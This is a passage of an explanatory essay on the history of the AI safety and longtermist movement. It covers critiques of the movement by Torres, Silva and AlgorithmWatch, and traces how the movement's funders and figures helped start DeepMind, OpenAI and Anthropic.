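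Torres also asks what people would refuse to do if they thought paradise was at stake. Brennan replies that longtermists discuss alarming thought experiments but rarely act on them, and that effective altruists universally condemned Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's largest new donor, when his fraud came to light. This reply is mostly fair, but the condemnation came after the money was gone, and a movement that teaches people to maximise good consequences particularly needs firm limits on how they do it.

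In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) looked for effects of this ancestry in 69,290 conference papers. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and 11% mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The method partly explains this result, because a language model had to put each paper in a single category and the definition of ethics included discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore count as ethics even if its authors called it safety research. Still, the figures show that people who study catastrophic AI seldom consider race. Possible reasons include eugenic roots and ordinary specialisation.

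A better criticism, which doesn't depend on ancestry, comes from AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). The report accepts that long-term risks deserve attention, but objects that AGI receives too much of it while existing models already need governing. It cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety. Silva quotes Max Tegmark's reply to such concerns, that other issues will cease to matter once everyone is extinct. This is true, but it justifies setting those issues aside only if extinction is likely and work on preventing it competes with work on them.

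### The companies they feared

DeepMind's founders met their first major investor through the Singularity Institute. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg attended the Singularity Summit hoping to meet Thiel, and Yudkowsky introduced them. Thiel's venture fund and Tallinn both backed the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they did not trust Google with AI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai". He was teasing a critic, but the remark fits what he had said about *Superintelligence*. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) says that "doomer" writing inspired Altman to found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined its board.

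Anthropic's ties are the closest. Dario Amodei, who had debated Yudkowsky in October 2013 and later advised Open Philanthropy, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried's businesses invested about $500 million the next year. doc.surf reports that Tallinn had earlier lent Bankman-Fried about $100 million and had recalled it by 2018. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025.

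The network therefore supplied money, introductions and motives to three leading AI companies, but it is much less certain that powerful AI would have arrived later without it. The decisive advances in deep learning came mostly from universities and Google. Transformer points out that OpenAI built its first GPT model a year after Google introduced the design behind it, when training a language model took only a few specialised chips. Others would probably have done the same before long. But DeepMind needed investors when few would fund AGI research, so the network may well have brought the race forward by some years.

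In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres claims that ideology is as essential as profit in explaining the race to build AGI. That is plausible for why the early AGI companies were founded, since AGI was an unpromising way to make money in 2010. Profit explains far more of what happened after ChatGPT, when companies with no interest in Bostrom or Yudkowsky spent enormous sums to catch up.

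Defenders of the companies reply that somebody was going to build AGI, so it's better for cautious people to be among the leaders, and they can point to the safety researchers these companies employ. But in the Oxford institute's racing model, adding hostile teams usually makes disaster more likely, and people who start a company because they distrust its rivals care who wins. The defence works only if their caution outweighs the extra competition, which nobody has shown.

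Tallinn has funded both sides of this dispute. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that PauseAI Global receive $1,017,000 from him and $480,000 from Moskovitz. PauseAI Global campaigns to stop companies like the one the two men had helped to start.
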